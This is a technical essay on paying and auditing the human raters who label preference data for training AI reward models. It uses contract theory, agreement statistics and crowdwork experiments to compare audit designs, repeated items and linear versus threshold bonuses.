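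Copying an AI system's judgement is a more serious threat. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study workers who receive an AI suggestion with each task and can simply accept it. A worker who does this fails an audit only when the AI is wrong. If that happens with probability q, the condition for a single label becomes aSq ≥ e, and the condition for a batch becomes (1 − q)^k ≤ (w − e)/w. These are the numbers of audits needed when the whole batch is at stake:

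| How often the shortcut is wrong | Audits if e = 0.4w | Audits if e = 0.9w |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin flip) | 1 | 4 |
| 25% | 2 | 9 |
| 10% | 5 | 22 |
| 5% | 10 | 45 |
| 1% | 51 | 230 |

The number of audits needed still does not depend on the size of the batch, but it is no longer tiny, and a small batch may not contain that many labels. Suppose a batch has 100 labels, care costs 90 cents and the AI is wrong 1% of the time. Even if the company audits every label, it must pay at least $1.42 per label to make care worthwhile.

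Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain effort rises without limit as the AI improves. If the payment is a simple sum of rewards for correct answers, the amount needed grows at least in proportion to 1/q. More elaborate rules can slow this growth.

Their remedy is to plant tasks in which the AI's suggestion is deliberately wrong and pay a bonus for catching the error. The reward for effort then depends on how many tasks are planted, regardless of the AI's accuracy on the others. A rater who always copies the AI's suggestion would fail every planted task, so auditing one would be enough to catch that rater, provided it looked like all the other tasks.

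A company can do this only if it controls the suggestions. If raters paste the answers into their own chatbot, the company has to find pairs that chatbots tend to get wrong. Yin and colleagues consider this a weaker option because it may distort the mix of tasks.

This problem doesn't always matter. Gao and colleagues observe that if a free signal matched the truth perfectly, no amount of checking would persuade anyone to work harder, and the principal would have no reason to want them to. The problem matters when an AI is nearly always right and the company is paying people to catch the remaining errors.

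### What a few audits miss

A few audits can motivate a rater without measuring how good the rater's work is. Liu, Wang and colleagues treat motivation and measurement as separate problems that need different numbers of audits. For example, a rater who takes care on 60% of labels and guesses on the rest agrees with a perfect checker 80% of the time. That rater passes four audits in a row 41% of the time, so a company that sees four passes has learned little about the rater's work. It relies on the rater having known the odds of being caught beforehand and decided that guessing was not worth it.

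Audits are even worse at finding rare errors. If 1% of the labels in a large batch are bad, 20 audits have only an 18% chance of finding a bad one. The principal would need about 300 audits for a 95% chance.

This does not matter much for ordinary laziness. With four audits and $1 labels, a single guess in an otherwise careful batch has a 4/N chance of being audited and, if audited, a one-half chance of costing the rater N dollars. The average loss is therefore $2, while the guess saves at most 90 cents.

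Auditing few labels becomes a problem if somebody outside the contract wants particular labels to be wrong. For example, a software firm might pay raters to prefer answers that recommend its product. A rater who deliberately picks the worse answer will fail if the principal audits that label. The probability of that audit is 4/N and the loss from failing is N dollars, so the expected loss is $4 whatever the size of the batch. Any bribe above $4 makes the misreport profitable.

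The expected loss from one misreport is generally kw, so the principal would need 50 audits in every batch to deter a $50 bribe for a single label. In a batch of 1,000 labels, those audits would still miss the corrupted label 95% of the time.

A rater who misreports more labels loses less per label on average, because they can lose the pay only once. With four audits, corrupting 100 of 1,000 labels costs the rater an average of $3.44 per corrupted label. Corrupting all 1,000 costs only $1 per label, although the principal is certain to find out.

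The same contract can also lead a rater who has guessed on a few labels to guess on the rest. Suppose a rater guesses on the first ten labels in the batch of 100, where care costs 90 cents and there are four audits. Taking care over the other 90 would leave them less than a dollar better off on average, while guessing on those too would leave them $6.25 better off. Adding audits makes this worse, because it lowers the chance that the rater will earn anything for careful work.

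All-or-nothing stakes also work only if honest raters never fail an audit. With four audits per batch, a careful rater who disagreed with the checker on one pair in twenty would lose the whole batch's pay nearly one time in five. Their average pay would fall to about $81, less than the $90 their effort costs them, so they would do better to guess or turn the job down.

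## Audits without a right answer

Even a careful rater will usually disagree with the auditor on more than one preference pair in twenty. Liu, Wang and colleagues reproduce a pair of answers to the question "What is the history of the bed?" from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated model answers. Both answers start with simple platforms, move on to canopy beds in the Middle Ages and end with the variety of beds on sale today. Two people could read both closely and choose differently. The auditor's label is also an opinion, so if the rater picks one answer and the auditor picks the other, the company can't conclude that either of them made a mistake.

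### How often two careful judges agree

Suppose a careful rater picks answer A with probability p, the auditor picks A with probability q, and neither sees the other's choice. They agree if both pick A or both pick B, which happens with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

Let g be the average of 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2) over all the pairs in a batch. A careful rater then agrees with the auditor at rate (1 + g)/2. A coin flip agrees half the time, whatever the auditor thinks. A rater with commitment η takes care on a share η of the labels and flips a coin on the rest, so their overall agreement rate is

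η(1 + g)/2 + (1 − η)/2 = (1 + gη)/2.

The number g measures how informative the audit is (Liu, Wang and colleagues call it c). At g = 1, the auditor is the perfect checker assumed so far. At g = 0, careful and careless raters agree with the auditor equally often, so audits provide no information about care.

g is small when people are almost evenly split between two answers. If 73% of people prefer answer A, a rater and an auditor drawn from that population agree only 61% of the time, and g for that pair is 0.21. If 55% prefer A, they agree 50.5% of the time. An auditor who always picked the more popular answer would do better, but would still agree with careful raters on only 73% of pairs like the first.

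Differences in taste also lower g, and can make it negative. If 73% of raters prefer A but 73% of auditors prefer B, a careful rater agrees with the auditor 39% of the time, less than the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

The formula assumes that raters take equal care over every pair. A rater who judges the obvious pairs properly and guesses on the close ones will have an agreement rate almost as high as a careful rater's, because even careful raters often disagree on close pairs. Yet errors on the closest pairs did the most damage to the reward models Wu trained.

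### Agreement in recent datasets

If both judges are careful, g is twice their agreement rate minus one, so studies of human agreement give an idea of its size.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where researchers compare AI answers to questions about the scientific literature. A second expert from a closely related field repeated 400 of the comparisons and made the same choice in 82% of them. Agreement ranged from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. The overall rate gives a g of about 0.64, although the conversion is rough because the experts could also declare a tie. Conditions were favourable, since every expert had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training.

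*GDPval* (2025) had industry experts compare work produced by AI models, such as documents and spreadsheets, with the work of human professionals. Two experts judging the same comparison agreed 70.8% of the time, with half credit if only one of them called a tie. Flipping a coin would score 50% on average under this rule, whatever the other expert decided, so g is 0.42. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. This suggests that g could be lower when raters compare two good answers. Audits of such work are also expensive, since each judgement took an expert 109 minutes on average, which *GDPval* values at $86.

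Raters agree less on subjective tasks. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged each of 400 pairs of replies in conversations about dementia care. Their Fleiss' κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.52. When raters choose between two equally popular answers, κ equals g. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56% of the time, which gives a g of 0.12.

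These figures are consistent with older ones. The researchers behind the 2022 HH-RLHF dataset agreed with their raters about 63% of the time, which gives a g of 0.26. Participants in Wu's 2026 experiment matched that dataset's labels 56.1% of the time.

Low agreement can come from careless judges as well as from ambiguous pairs. Two judges with commitments η₁ and η₂ agree at rate (1 + η₁η₂g)/2. With g = 0.26, agreement would fall to 56% if each judge took care on about 68% of the labels. Agreement figures like these may therefore understate g.

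### Paying for agreement

Suppose the company pays a bonus b whenever an audited label agrees with the auditor's. Care raises the chance of agreement from 1/2 to (1 + g)/2. If the company audits each label with probability a, care raises the average bonus by abg/2, which must be at least the cost of care, e. The audit probability must therefore be at least

a = 2e/(gb).

With e = $0.40 and b = $20, the company has to audit 4% of labels if audits are perfect, 8% if g = 0.5, and 40% if g = 0.1.

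A larger bonus b lowers the audit rate but not the average bonus paid. At the lowest workable audit rate, a careful rater earns an average bonus of e(1 + 1/g) per label. If careful work costs the rater 40 cents per label, that average is $1.20 at g = 0.5. At g = 0.1 it is $4.40, and a rater who flips a coin would average $4.

The company could try to recover the excess by cutting base pay. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that if raters are indifferent to risk and payments can take any value, a simple bonus of this kind achieves the first-best however noisy the audits are. But at g = 0.1, if the rater has no better use for their time, base pay would have to be minus $4 per label, so raters would be paying to work, which limited liability rules out.

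Making pay for the whole batch depend on a few audits is no longer practical either, because at g = 0.5 a careful rater passes four audits in a row only 32% of the time.

Noisy audits also weaken the case for rare checks with large stakes. For a batch of 100 labels with g = 0.5, a careful rater earns an average of $120 in bonuses under either a $20 bonus with an 8% audit rate or a $200 bonus with a 0.8% audit rate. The rater almost always earns some bonus under the first contract, but earns none 55% of the time under the second. Most people would want extra pay to accept the second contract.

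*Disputes, Debt and Equity* (Duncan and Nolan, 2017) studies a similar problem in lending, where a risk-averse borrower reports their income to a lender whose audits can be mistaken. Random audits with heavy penalties suit accurate audits, but when audits can be wrong, they sometimes punish honest borrowers who have had a bad year and can least afford it. The best contract therefore has smaller penalties, and the lender audits more often to make up for the weaker deterrent. Duncan and Nolan show that it can be best to audit every sufficiently low report and no others. They also cite a 1995 model by Haubrich, in which efficient contracts rarely use audits that reveal little.

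Only part of this carries over to labelling. A lender can limit its audits to low reports, but a company that wanted to audit with certainty would have to check every label. The argument for smaller stakes and more frequent audits does apply to raters who dislike risk. Where g is near 0.1, as in the persuasiveness task, Haubrich's result suggests that auditing may not be worth the money.

### Telling a careful rater from a careless one

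Noisy audits are an even bigger problem for measuring a rater's care than for motivating it, because the company has to see past the luck in each result. Suppose it wants to distinguish two kinds of rater, who agree with the auditor at rates P₁ and P₀, with a 5% chance of error each way. Treating the average of many audits as normally distributed, the number of audits needed is about

n = 1.645² × [√(P₁(1 − P₁)) + √(P₀(1 − P₀))]² / (P₁ − P₀)².

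The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution.

At g = 0.5, a fully careful rater agrees with the checker 75% of the time and a rater who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time, so 38 audits are enough to tell them apart. A rater who takes care on 80% of labels agrees 70% of the time, and telling that rater from a fully careful one takes about 860 audits. With a perfect checker, these comparisons would take 5 and 29 audits, because a single disagreement would show that a rater was not fully careful.

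The table applies these formulas to the agreement rates above. The audit probabilities again assume that care costs 40 cents and the bonus is $20.

| Task | Agreement | g | Audit probability for incentives | Audits to tell full care from coin flips | Audits to tell full care from 80% care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific answers, experts | 82% | 0.64 | 6% | 21 | 440 |
| Professional work, experts | 71% | 0.42 | 10% | 56 | 1,300 |
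| HH-RLHF, researchers and raters | 63% | 0.26 | 15% | 155 | 3,800 |
| Persuasiveness | 56% | 0.12 | 33% | 750 | 18,600 |

Halving g doubles the audit probability needed for incentives, but it roughly quadruples the number of audits needed for measurement. At 1,000 labels a week, a rater would take more than four months to produce the 18,600 labels in the last row.

A cleverer test might do better than counting agreements, but there is a limit. Liu, Wang and colleagues derive a lower bound that holds for any test, even one that knows exactly what share of people prefer each answer. The two error rates must add up to at least

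(1/2) × exp(−nD),

where n is the number of audits and D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how different the two raters' labels look statistically. They calculated this bound for four public datasets. For PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, a company would need to audit 100 to 500 labels per rater to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the company assesses them weekly, Liu, Wang and colleagues consider this infeasible. Having the experts do the labelling instead would only raise the question of how to assess the experts.

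The fourth dataset, Skywork, needs far fewer audits because most of its pairs have a clear winner. When a pair divides people almost evenly, careful labels look much like coin flips, so each audit gives even a perfect test little evidence of the rater's care. Suppose the company wants to tell full care from 80% care, with error rates that add up to 10%. The bound implies at least 1,900 audits if people split 60 to 40 on every pair, and at least 28 if they split 95 to 5.

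Skywork is a curated selection of public preference data, and curation can remove close calls. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used AI judges to compare corrections of ungrammatical text and kept only the pairs on which all three judgements agreed. Four people then checked 50 of the kept pairs and 50 of the discarded ones. Where the people reached a consensus, it matched the AI label on 77.4% of the kept pairs and 57.9% of the discarded ones. They also agreed with one another more often on the kept pairs. A company could audit only clear-cut pairs, but it would then learn little about how raters handle close calls.

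The bounds for the four datasets are only indicative, because Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated the underlying preference shares instead of having many people vote on each pair. They used reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback, and human ratings of individual answers for HelpSteer. Skywork's reward model came from the dataset's own developers, so it may make the pairs look more clear-cut than human raters would find them.

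### Guessing the auditor

Another problem with paying for agreement is that the rater earns most by reporting whatever they expect the auditor to choose, and more audits can't solve it. Suppose a rater reads both answers carefully and prefers B, but thinks the auditor will choose A with probability 0.55. If the company audits the label, the rater expects to win the bonus 55% of the time by reporting A and 45% of the time by reporting B. With a $20 bonus and an 8% audit rate, reporting B honestly earns the rater an average of 72 cents per label, which is 16 cents less than reporting A and 8 cents less than flipping a coin.

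The rater still has a reason to read the answers, because reading them helps predict the auditor's choice. Raters paid under this contract can therefore put in effort without reporting their own preferences.

These audits distort minority preferences most. Suppose 70% of people prefer blunt answers to tactful ones, and both raters and auditors come from this population. If the raters know the split, those who prefer tact will report preferring bluntness, and the labels will go from 70–30 to unanimous. With honest labels, a Bradley-Terry reward model would score the blunt answer 0.85 higher. With unanimous labels, no finite gap fits best, so training widens the gap until some other constraint stops it.

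Some training methods depend on the information this would destroy. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the fraction of annotators who prefer each answer as a training signal. If every annotator expected the auditor to reject the tactful answer and labelled accordingly, the fraction recorded as preferring it would be zero, even if some annotators liked it.

The company might even mistake the change for an improvement if it judges quality by how often raters agree with the auditor. In this example, honest raters agree 58% of the time, and raters who guess the auditor's answer agree 70% of the time.

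How serious this is depends on what raters know. A new rater with no information about the auditor may reasonably assume that the auditor shares their taste, in which case honest answers earn the most. But raters learn a little about the auditor's taste from each audit result they see, so the problem is likely to grow with experience. It also depends on what the company wants. If the auditor applies a written policy on, say, medical advice, the company may be happy for raters to predict how the policy applies. Guessing what the auditor prefers does harm when the company wants to learn what different people prefer.

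### Showing the same pair twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose putting some pairs into the batch twice and checking whether the rater makes the same choice both times. This doesn't penalise raters for unusual tastes, because they only have to agree with themselves. It also saves the company the cost of an expert, since each check requires just one more label from the same rater.

In their model, a coin-flip label matches its repeat half the time. A careful label matches with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ measures how unstable careful judgements are. The overall rate of self-agreement is

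(1 + (1 − δ)η)/2,

which is the earlier formula with 1 − δ in place of g. A repeat is therefore more informative than an audit whenever 1 − δ is larger than g. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared simulated repeats with their lower bound for expert audits, and the repeats did better over a wide range of sample sizes. The advantage was greatest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most pairs are close calls.

These results depend on δ being small. Liu, Wang and colleagues assumed a value of 0.02 in their main contract simulations and tried values up to 0.20, but they did not measure it in human raters. Zhao and colleagues had the same experts repeat comparisons after at least two weeks, and the experts made the same choice 94% of the time. If the experts were always careful, δ was about 0.12. At that level, distinguishing full care from 80% care would take about 120 repeats or about 440 audits by a second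 expert.

Other raters are much less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, where only one answer drew on personal information about them. An outside auditor could hardly judge such pairs for them, so repeating comparisons looks like a natural check. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. If they were careful both times, δ was about 0.64, and the company would need around 1,900 repeats to distinguish full care from 80% care.

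In the same study, people repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences but only 58.6% of their slight ones. Close pairs seem to make people disagree with themselves as well as with each other. The sample is small, but this casts doubt on one advantage that Liu, Wang and colleagues claim for repeats, which is that they work equally well however close the pairs are.

The formula also assumes that a rater who was careful the first time will be careful the second time. If raters decide afresh each time, they take care on both labels only η² of the time, and η² replaces η in the formula. With δ = 0, a rater who takes care on 80% of labels would then match themselves 82% of the time instead of 90%. A company using the original formula would conclude that this rater took care on only 64% of labels.

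A bigger weakness is that a careless rater can still be consistent. A rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice every time and score higher than the experts' 94%. If pay depends on consistency, this rater earns more than a careful one for less work.

Changing how the pair appears can expose some of these rules. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two answers were, and repeated some pairs after a substantial delay with the answers in reverse order. With preference labels, this design would expose someone who always chose the left-hand answer, because they would contradict themselves on every repeat. It would miss someone who always chose the longer answer, and might miss someone who pasted each pair into a chatbot.

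Even careful raters can consistently misunderstand the task. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Each could give the same answers every time, so repeated items would not reveal that they were answering different questions.

Raters can be inconsistent without being lazy. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion, or form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority view of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. They see this as evidence that inconsistency biases results rather than averaging out.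 A company that paid for consistency would therefore influence which opinions its data contained, as well as how carefully raters worked.

A company could combine repeats with a smaller number of expert audits. Suppose g = 0.5 and always choosing the longer answer matches the auditor 60% of the time, compared with 75% for careful judgement. Distinguishing the two would take about 100 audits, far fewer than the 860 needed to detect a rater who is careless on one label in five. The company could then use cheap repeats to detect occasional random answers and reserve expert audits for raters who are suspiciously consistent.

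## Turning audit results into pay

Expert audits and repeats both give a company an agreement rate for each rater, which it then has to turn into pay. It could offer a bonus to raters who reach a threshold, such as 70% agreement, or use linear pay, where each extra percentage point of agreement earns the rater the same amount. Employers commonly use both kinds of contract. The better choice depends on how much raters dislike risk and how finely they can adjust their effort.

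### The model

Liu, Wang and colleagues compare the two rules in a principal-agent model. The company announces a pay rule, the rater chooses a commitment level η, and the company then audits k labels and pays the rater according to the rule. The company knows g and the rater's costs, but it can't see η. The company's shortfall is the gap between its payoff and the first-best payoff.

The results depend on these assumptions:

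- The rater is risk-averse, so the company has to pay more on average if pay depends partly on luck.
- The rater can choose any η from 0 to 1, and each step up costs more than the last. Going from 95% to 96% is harder than going from 50% to 51%. (The earlier examples in which every label cost the same to judge carefully are simpler.)
- The company gains from extra care, but by less and less. This fits the evidence that a few random labels do little harm to a reward model.
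- Pay has a floor and a ceiling, but the range between them is wide enough to compensate the rater for any level of care.
- The first-best η is above 0 and below 1. This excludes the case where a fully careful rater always agrees with a perfect auditor and luck plays no part.
- Audit results are independent of one another, and each is an agreement with probability (1 + gη)/2.

### Linear pay

Suppose a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, and taking care on a share η of them costs the rater $400 × η² in time and effort. The company wants η = 0.9. At that level, raising η by one percentage point costs the rater about $7.20. If g = 0.5, the rater agrees with the auditor 72.5% of the time.

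One more point of commitment raises the expected agreement rate by g/2, or a quarter of a point. To make that extra point of commitment worth $7.20 to the rater, the company has to pay $28.80 for each point of agreement. In general, the slope of the pay rule is 2E′/g, where E′ is the marginal cost of commitment. To pay $1,000 a week on average, the company pays $1,000 to a rater with 72.5% agreement and $352 to one with 50%.

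The slope does not depend on the number of audits, but the role of luck does. The agreement rate over k audits has a variance of (1 − g²η²)/(4k). Multiplying by the square of the slope gives the variance of the rater's pay:

E′²/(Ik), where I = g²/(1 − g²η²).

The Fisher information of one audit, I, measures how much a single result reveals about η. A mildly risk-averse rater wants extra pay roughly in proportion to the variance of their pay, so the company's shortfall shrinks as 1/(Ik), halving when the number of audits, k, doubles.

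Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no contract can make the shortfall shrink at a faster rate. To motivate a rater, a pay rule must make the average reward rise with η as fast as the cost of care does. The Cramér-Rao inequality implies that any such rule based on k audits has a variance of at least E′²/(Ik). A more elaborate contract might do slightly better than linear pay at a particular k, but its advantage could not keep growing as k increases.

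Audit quality matters a great deal. At η = 0.9, I is 2.36 when g = 0.9 and 0.31 when g = 0.5, so the better audit carries about 7.5 times as much information. With linear pay, 20 audits at g = 0.9 are worth about 150 at g = 0.5, or about 660 at g = 0.26, the figure for HH-RLHF. The ratio is so large because a more informative audit's result responds more strongly to care, which lets the company use a gentler pay slope, and is also less random.

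### When one audit is enough

If the rater is risk-neutral, variance in pay costs the company nothing, so a single audit can be enough. In the example, a contract with one audit would pay the rater $1,792 for an agreement and charge them $1,088 for a disagreement. Average pay is still $1,000, and the rater still gains $7.20 from one more point of commitment. But few people would accept a week's work on those terms, and limited liability would forbid the charge. Extra audits are valuable because they make pay less variable, though they don't strengthen the incentive.

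### Why raters settle just above a threshold

With a bonus, extra care raises a rater's pay only if it lifts them over the threshold. A rater whose expected agreement rate is far above the threshold will almost certainly get the bonus, and one far below will almost certainly miss it. The reward for a little more care therefore follows a bell-shaped curve centred near the threshold. Raters take more care until, past the peak, this reward falls to the marginal cost of care. As the number of audits, k, grows, the curve narrows and the agreement rate at which raters stop moves closer to the threshold. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that this distance shrinks in proportion to √(log k/k).

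The company can't solve this by offering a tiny bonus, although with many audits even a small one would reward extra care near the threshold. Reaching η = 0.9 costs the rater $324 in total. If the bonus averaged less than that, the rater would do better to label by coin flip and forgo the bonus. So the bonus has to stay large, and a rater who is only just above the threshold will sometimes miss the bonus through bad luck. The chance of this shrinks only as 1/√(Ik log k), and so does the company's shortfall.

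The table continues the example with g = 0.5. For each number of audits, it uses the threshold and bonus that minimise variation in pay while making η = 0.9 the rater's best choice. The figures assume that the agreement rate is normally distributed and that the rater is only slightly risk-averse.

| Labels audited | Threshold | Bonus | Chance of missing the bonus | Standard deviation of pay, bonus | Standard deviation of pay, linear |
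|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.2% | $422 | 23% | $178 | $129 |
| 400 | 69.7% | $361 | 10% | $109 | $64 |
| 1,000 | 70.3% | $344 | 6% | $81 | $41 |

The cost of risk depends on the square of the standard deviation, so risk costs about twice as much under the bonus as under linear pay with 100 audits, and four times as much with 1,000. Suppose the rater would pay $5 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $100. With 100 audits, the risk then costs the company roughly $8 a week under linear pay and $16 under the bonus. Both amounts are small compared with the $300 the audits would cost at $3 each, so a company might reasonably choose whichever rule its raters find easier to understand.

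### Why ordinary error rates mislead

A standard statistical test treats the rater's commitment as fixed. Suppose the company audits 400 labels and sets the threshold at 60% agreement. A rater who always kept to η = 0.9 would fail less than once in 10 million tests, so the test looks extremely safe for careful raters.

But a rater who knows the threshold has no reason to stay at η = 0.9. Offered a $361 bonus for passing, they would do best to take care on only about 55% of labels, and would then miss the bonus about 6% of the time. To get back to η = 0.9, the company has to raise the threshold, which again leaves the rater close to it.

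Liu, Cai and colleagues show that the same problem affects a much wider class of tests, including bonuses based on the maximum-likelihood estimate of commitment, which is the level that best explains the observed labels. The problem also arises when people write model answers instead of comparing answers. In each case, a test's error rate falls exponentially with more data if behaviour is fixed, but the variance of the bonus outcome falls only as 1/√(k log k) if people adjust their effort to the test.

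### When raters have only a few effort levels

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, reach the opposite conclusion about which contract is better. In their model, where a risk-averse worker chooses from a finite list of actions, the shortfall from a well-designed bonus falls exponentially in k, and no contract has a faster exponential rate. The shortfall from linear pay still falls only as 1/k.

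Suppose a rater can choose only η = 0.9 or η = 0. The company can set the threshold just above 50%, the agreement rate of a coin flip, because the rater cannot choose a level in between. A careful rater is then far above the threshold and almost never misses the bonus. At g = 0.5, the shortfall eventually halves with about every six extra audits.

A bonus can cost less than linear pay even with few observations. In one of Frick and colleagues' numerical examples, the first-best cost of motivating the worker is about 16.1. With 20 observations, linear pay costs about 0.65 more than that, while a bonus with a suitable threshold costs at most 0.004 more.

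The best threshold in this model is as lenient as possible. When the company has plenty of data, occasionally passing a careless worker hardly weakens the incentive, but failing careful workers makes the job riskier, and the company must compensate them for that risk. Frick and colleagues cite a survey of firms that pay bonuses, in which the most common answer was that 75% to 100% of workers received one.

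The same reasoning favours checks that careful workers rarely fail. By Frick and colleagues' measure, a check that careless workers fail 80% of the time and careful workers fail 1% of the time is worth about twice as much per use as one that careless workers fail 99% of the time and careful workers fail 20% of the time.

A lenient threshold stops being best when raters would rather work carelessly for the lowest permitted pay than turn the job down, because it then pays careless raters too much. The company has to guard equally against both errors, so the shortfall shrinks more slowly as audits are added. In the example with two effort levels, halving the shortfall would take about 25 extra audits instead of six.

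The exponential result also depends on clear gaps between the effort levels. If the rater could also choose η = 0.8, the company would have to distinguish 72.5% agreement from 70%, and halving the shortfall would take about 450 audits. Frick and colleagues note that the exponential improvement disappears when effort can vary continuously.

Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that continuous effort is the more natural assumption for labelling. This seems right for ordinary carelessness, since a tired rater can always skim one more pair. A short list of effort levels may better describe a rater choosing between doing the work and clicking at random. A company worried mainly about random clicking could use a lenient bonus with few audits, but it should not expect that bonus to keep its other raters at 90%.

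### What happens when crowd workers get performance pay

Experiments suggest that performance pay can improve crowd work, though the effects are often modest. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, asked 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to proofread articles containing 20 planted typos. They offered everyone 50 cents, and a randomly chosen group could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. This group found 1.3 more typos on average than workers who were not offered a bonus.

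Giving workers the extra dollar unconditionally had the same effect but cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97. The unconditional dollar may have worked as well because employers on Mechanical Turk can reject poor work and pay nothing, so workers already risk losing their pay. When the researchers guaranteed payment to anyone who found a single typo, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer typos. The experiment may therefore understate how much a bonus would help where basic pay is secure.

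A second experiment, with 585 workers, varied the threshold. Workers who had to find 25% of the typos did about as well as those who had to find 75%, but requiring 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up. Workers who had to find "at least 5 typos" found 1.9 fewer than those who had to find 25%, although both thresholds came to 5 of the 20 typos. The workers did not know how many typos there were, so the percentage may have sounded more demanding. This fits the prediction that people aim for the threshold as they understand it.

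Bonus size also mattered. A bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect, and across the range that Ho and colleagues tested, workers found 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar. They suggest that small bonuses explain some earlier failures, including those in a study by Shaw and colleagues, which compared 14 incentive schemes and offered bonuses of only 3 cents. In that study, only one performance-pay scheme clearly improved the work, and it penalised workers for disagreeing with others.

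Performance pay improved results only on tasks where more effort led to better work. In a task closer in form to preference labelling, workers looked at 20 pairs of images and judged whether the images in each pair were identical. Those who could earn a $1 bonus for 80% accuracy did better than every other group, including one with a flat payment of $1.50. But bonuses made no significant difference when 220 workers transcribed handwriting or when 400 transcribed heavily accented speech. The handwriting was easy enough that workers averaged 95% without a bonus. Workers found the speech harder and averaged 75%, but those who spent longer on it did not do noticeably better.

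Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, found clear rules more cost-effective than a bonus for accuracy. They randomly assigned 307 people to label images under clear rules, incomplete rules or vague standards, for £4.50 with or without a £3 accuracy bonus. The bonus raised accuracy by about 3%, while clear rules raised it by 14% compared with vague standards. People with both were the most accurate, at about 87%, but took 32% longer than those with neither.

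None of these experiments used preference labels, and none compared a threshold bonus with linear pay. Liu, Cai and colleagues did offer a bonus to 90 people labelling preference data, but they were comparing types of test question, not ways of paying. Whether performance pay improves preference labels is therefore still unknown. The speech result is a reason for caution, because extra effort may also bring little extra agreement when raters compare two similar answers. A company could find out cheaply with the kind of pilot Ho and colleagues recommend. It would pay a small group a fixed amount and see whether the raters who spend longer on each pair agree with the auditor more often.

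## Which labels to audit

The pay rules above assume that the company audits a random sample of labels. It could instead audit labels that look suspicious, or mix golden questions (comparisons with known answers) in with the ordinary ones.

| | Random audits | Suspicion-based audits | Golden questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker judges | Submitted labels drawn by chance | Submitted labels that some signal singles out | Pairs settled in advance, which the company can reuse |
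| What a rater can foresee | How common audits are, but not which labels they will hit | Which kinds of label attract an audit | Which pairs are tests, if they stand out |
| What the company learns | How often the rater agrees with the auditor overall | Where errors are, but not how common they are | Whether the rater takes care on clear pairs |

Some projects combine these methods. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes preference labels collected from 3,603 raters in five countries. During training, 9.4% of the tasks were tests in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. Auditors also graded the quality of the raters' written reasons in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations. They did not grade the raters' choices, because the researchers had told raters to follow their own opinions and the audit would otherwise have penalised unusual tastes.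 The researchers removed more than 350 raters who failed several checks.

### Finding errors and counting them

The IRS, the US tax authority, audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and targets other audits at returns with high risk scores. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used IRS data to test ways of combining random and targeted audits. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment raised a lot of revenue but gave a badly biased estimate of the total underpayment. Adding even a few random audits greatly reduced the bias.

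The same problem arises with labels. Suppose 100 labels in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, and a signal flags 200 labels, 60 of which are wrong. If the company audits only the flagged labels, it will find that 30% are wrong, three times the true rate.

Now suppose it audits each flagged label with probability 20% and each of the others with probability 2.5%. It makes 60 audits on average and finds about 13 errors, whereas auditing 60 labels uniformly at random would find about six. It can still estimate the total number of errors by weighting each error it finds by the inverse of its audit probability, so a flagged error counts as five and an unflagged error as 40. The estimate is right on average but noisy, because each additional error found among the unflagged labels raises it by 40. Henderson and colleagues use this kind of weighting in their method, which raised about as much money as the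 alternatives and kept the estimate unbiased but increased its variance.

### Audit probabilities that depend on the report

Targeted audits can also strengthen incentives. In Gao and colleagues' peer-grading scheme, the teacher checks every grade with the same probability. In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019), the probability depends on the grade the student reports.

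In their model, an assignment is either good or poor. A student can spend effort worth c to form an opinion, and earns a reward R only if a teaching assistant checks the grade and agrees with it. The best scheme uses these probabilities:

check a "good" report with probability (c/R) / (P(poor | poor) − P(poor))

check a "poor" report with probability (c/R) / (P(good | good) − P(good))

Here P(poor) is the chance that a careful judge says "poor", and P(poor | poor) is the chance that a second careful judge says "poor" when the first one did.

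Suppose 80% of assignments are good, careful judges are right 90% of the time, and the reward is 25 times the cost of effort. A scheme with one fixed rate has to check half of all reports. The report-sensitive scheme checks 10% of "good" reports and 29% of "poor" ones. When three students grade each assignment, the chance that the assistant has to grade it too falls from 0.5 to 0.18. With ten students it is 0.23, because the assistant has to grade the assignment if any of them is due for a check.

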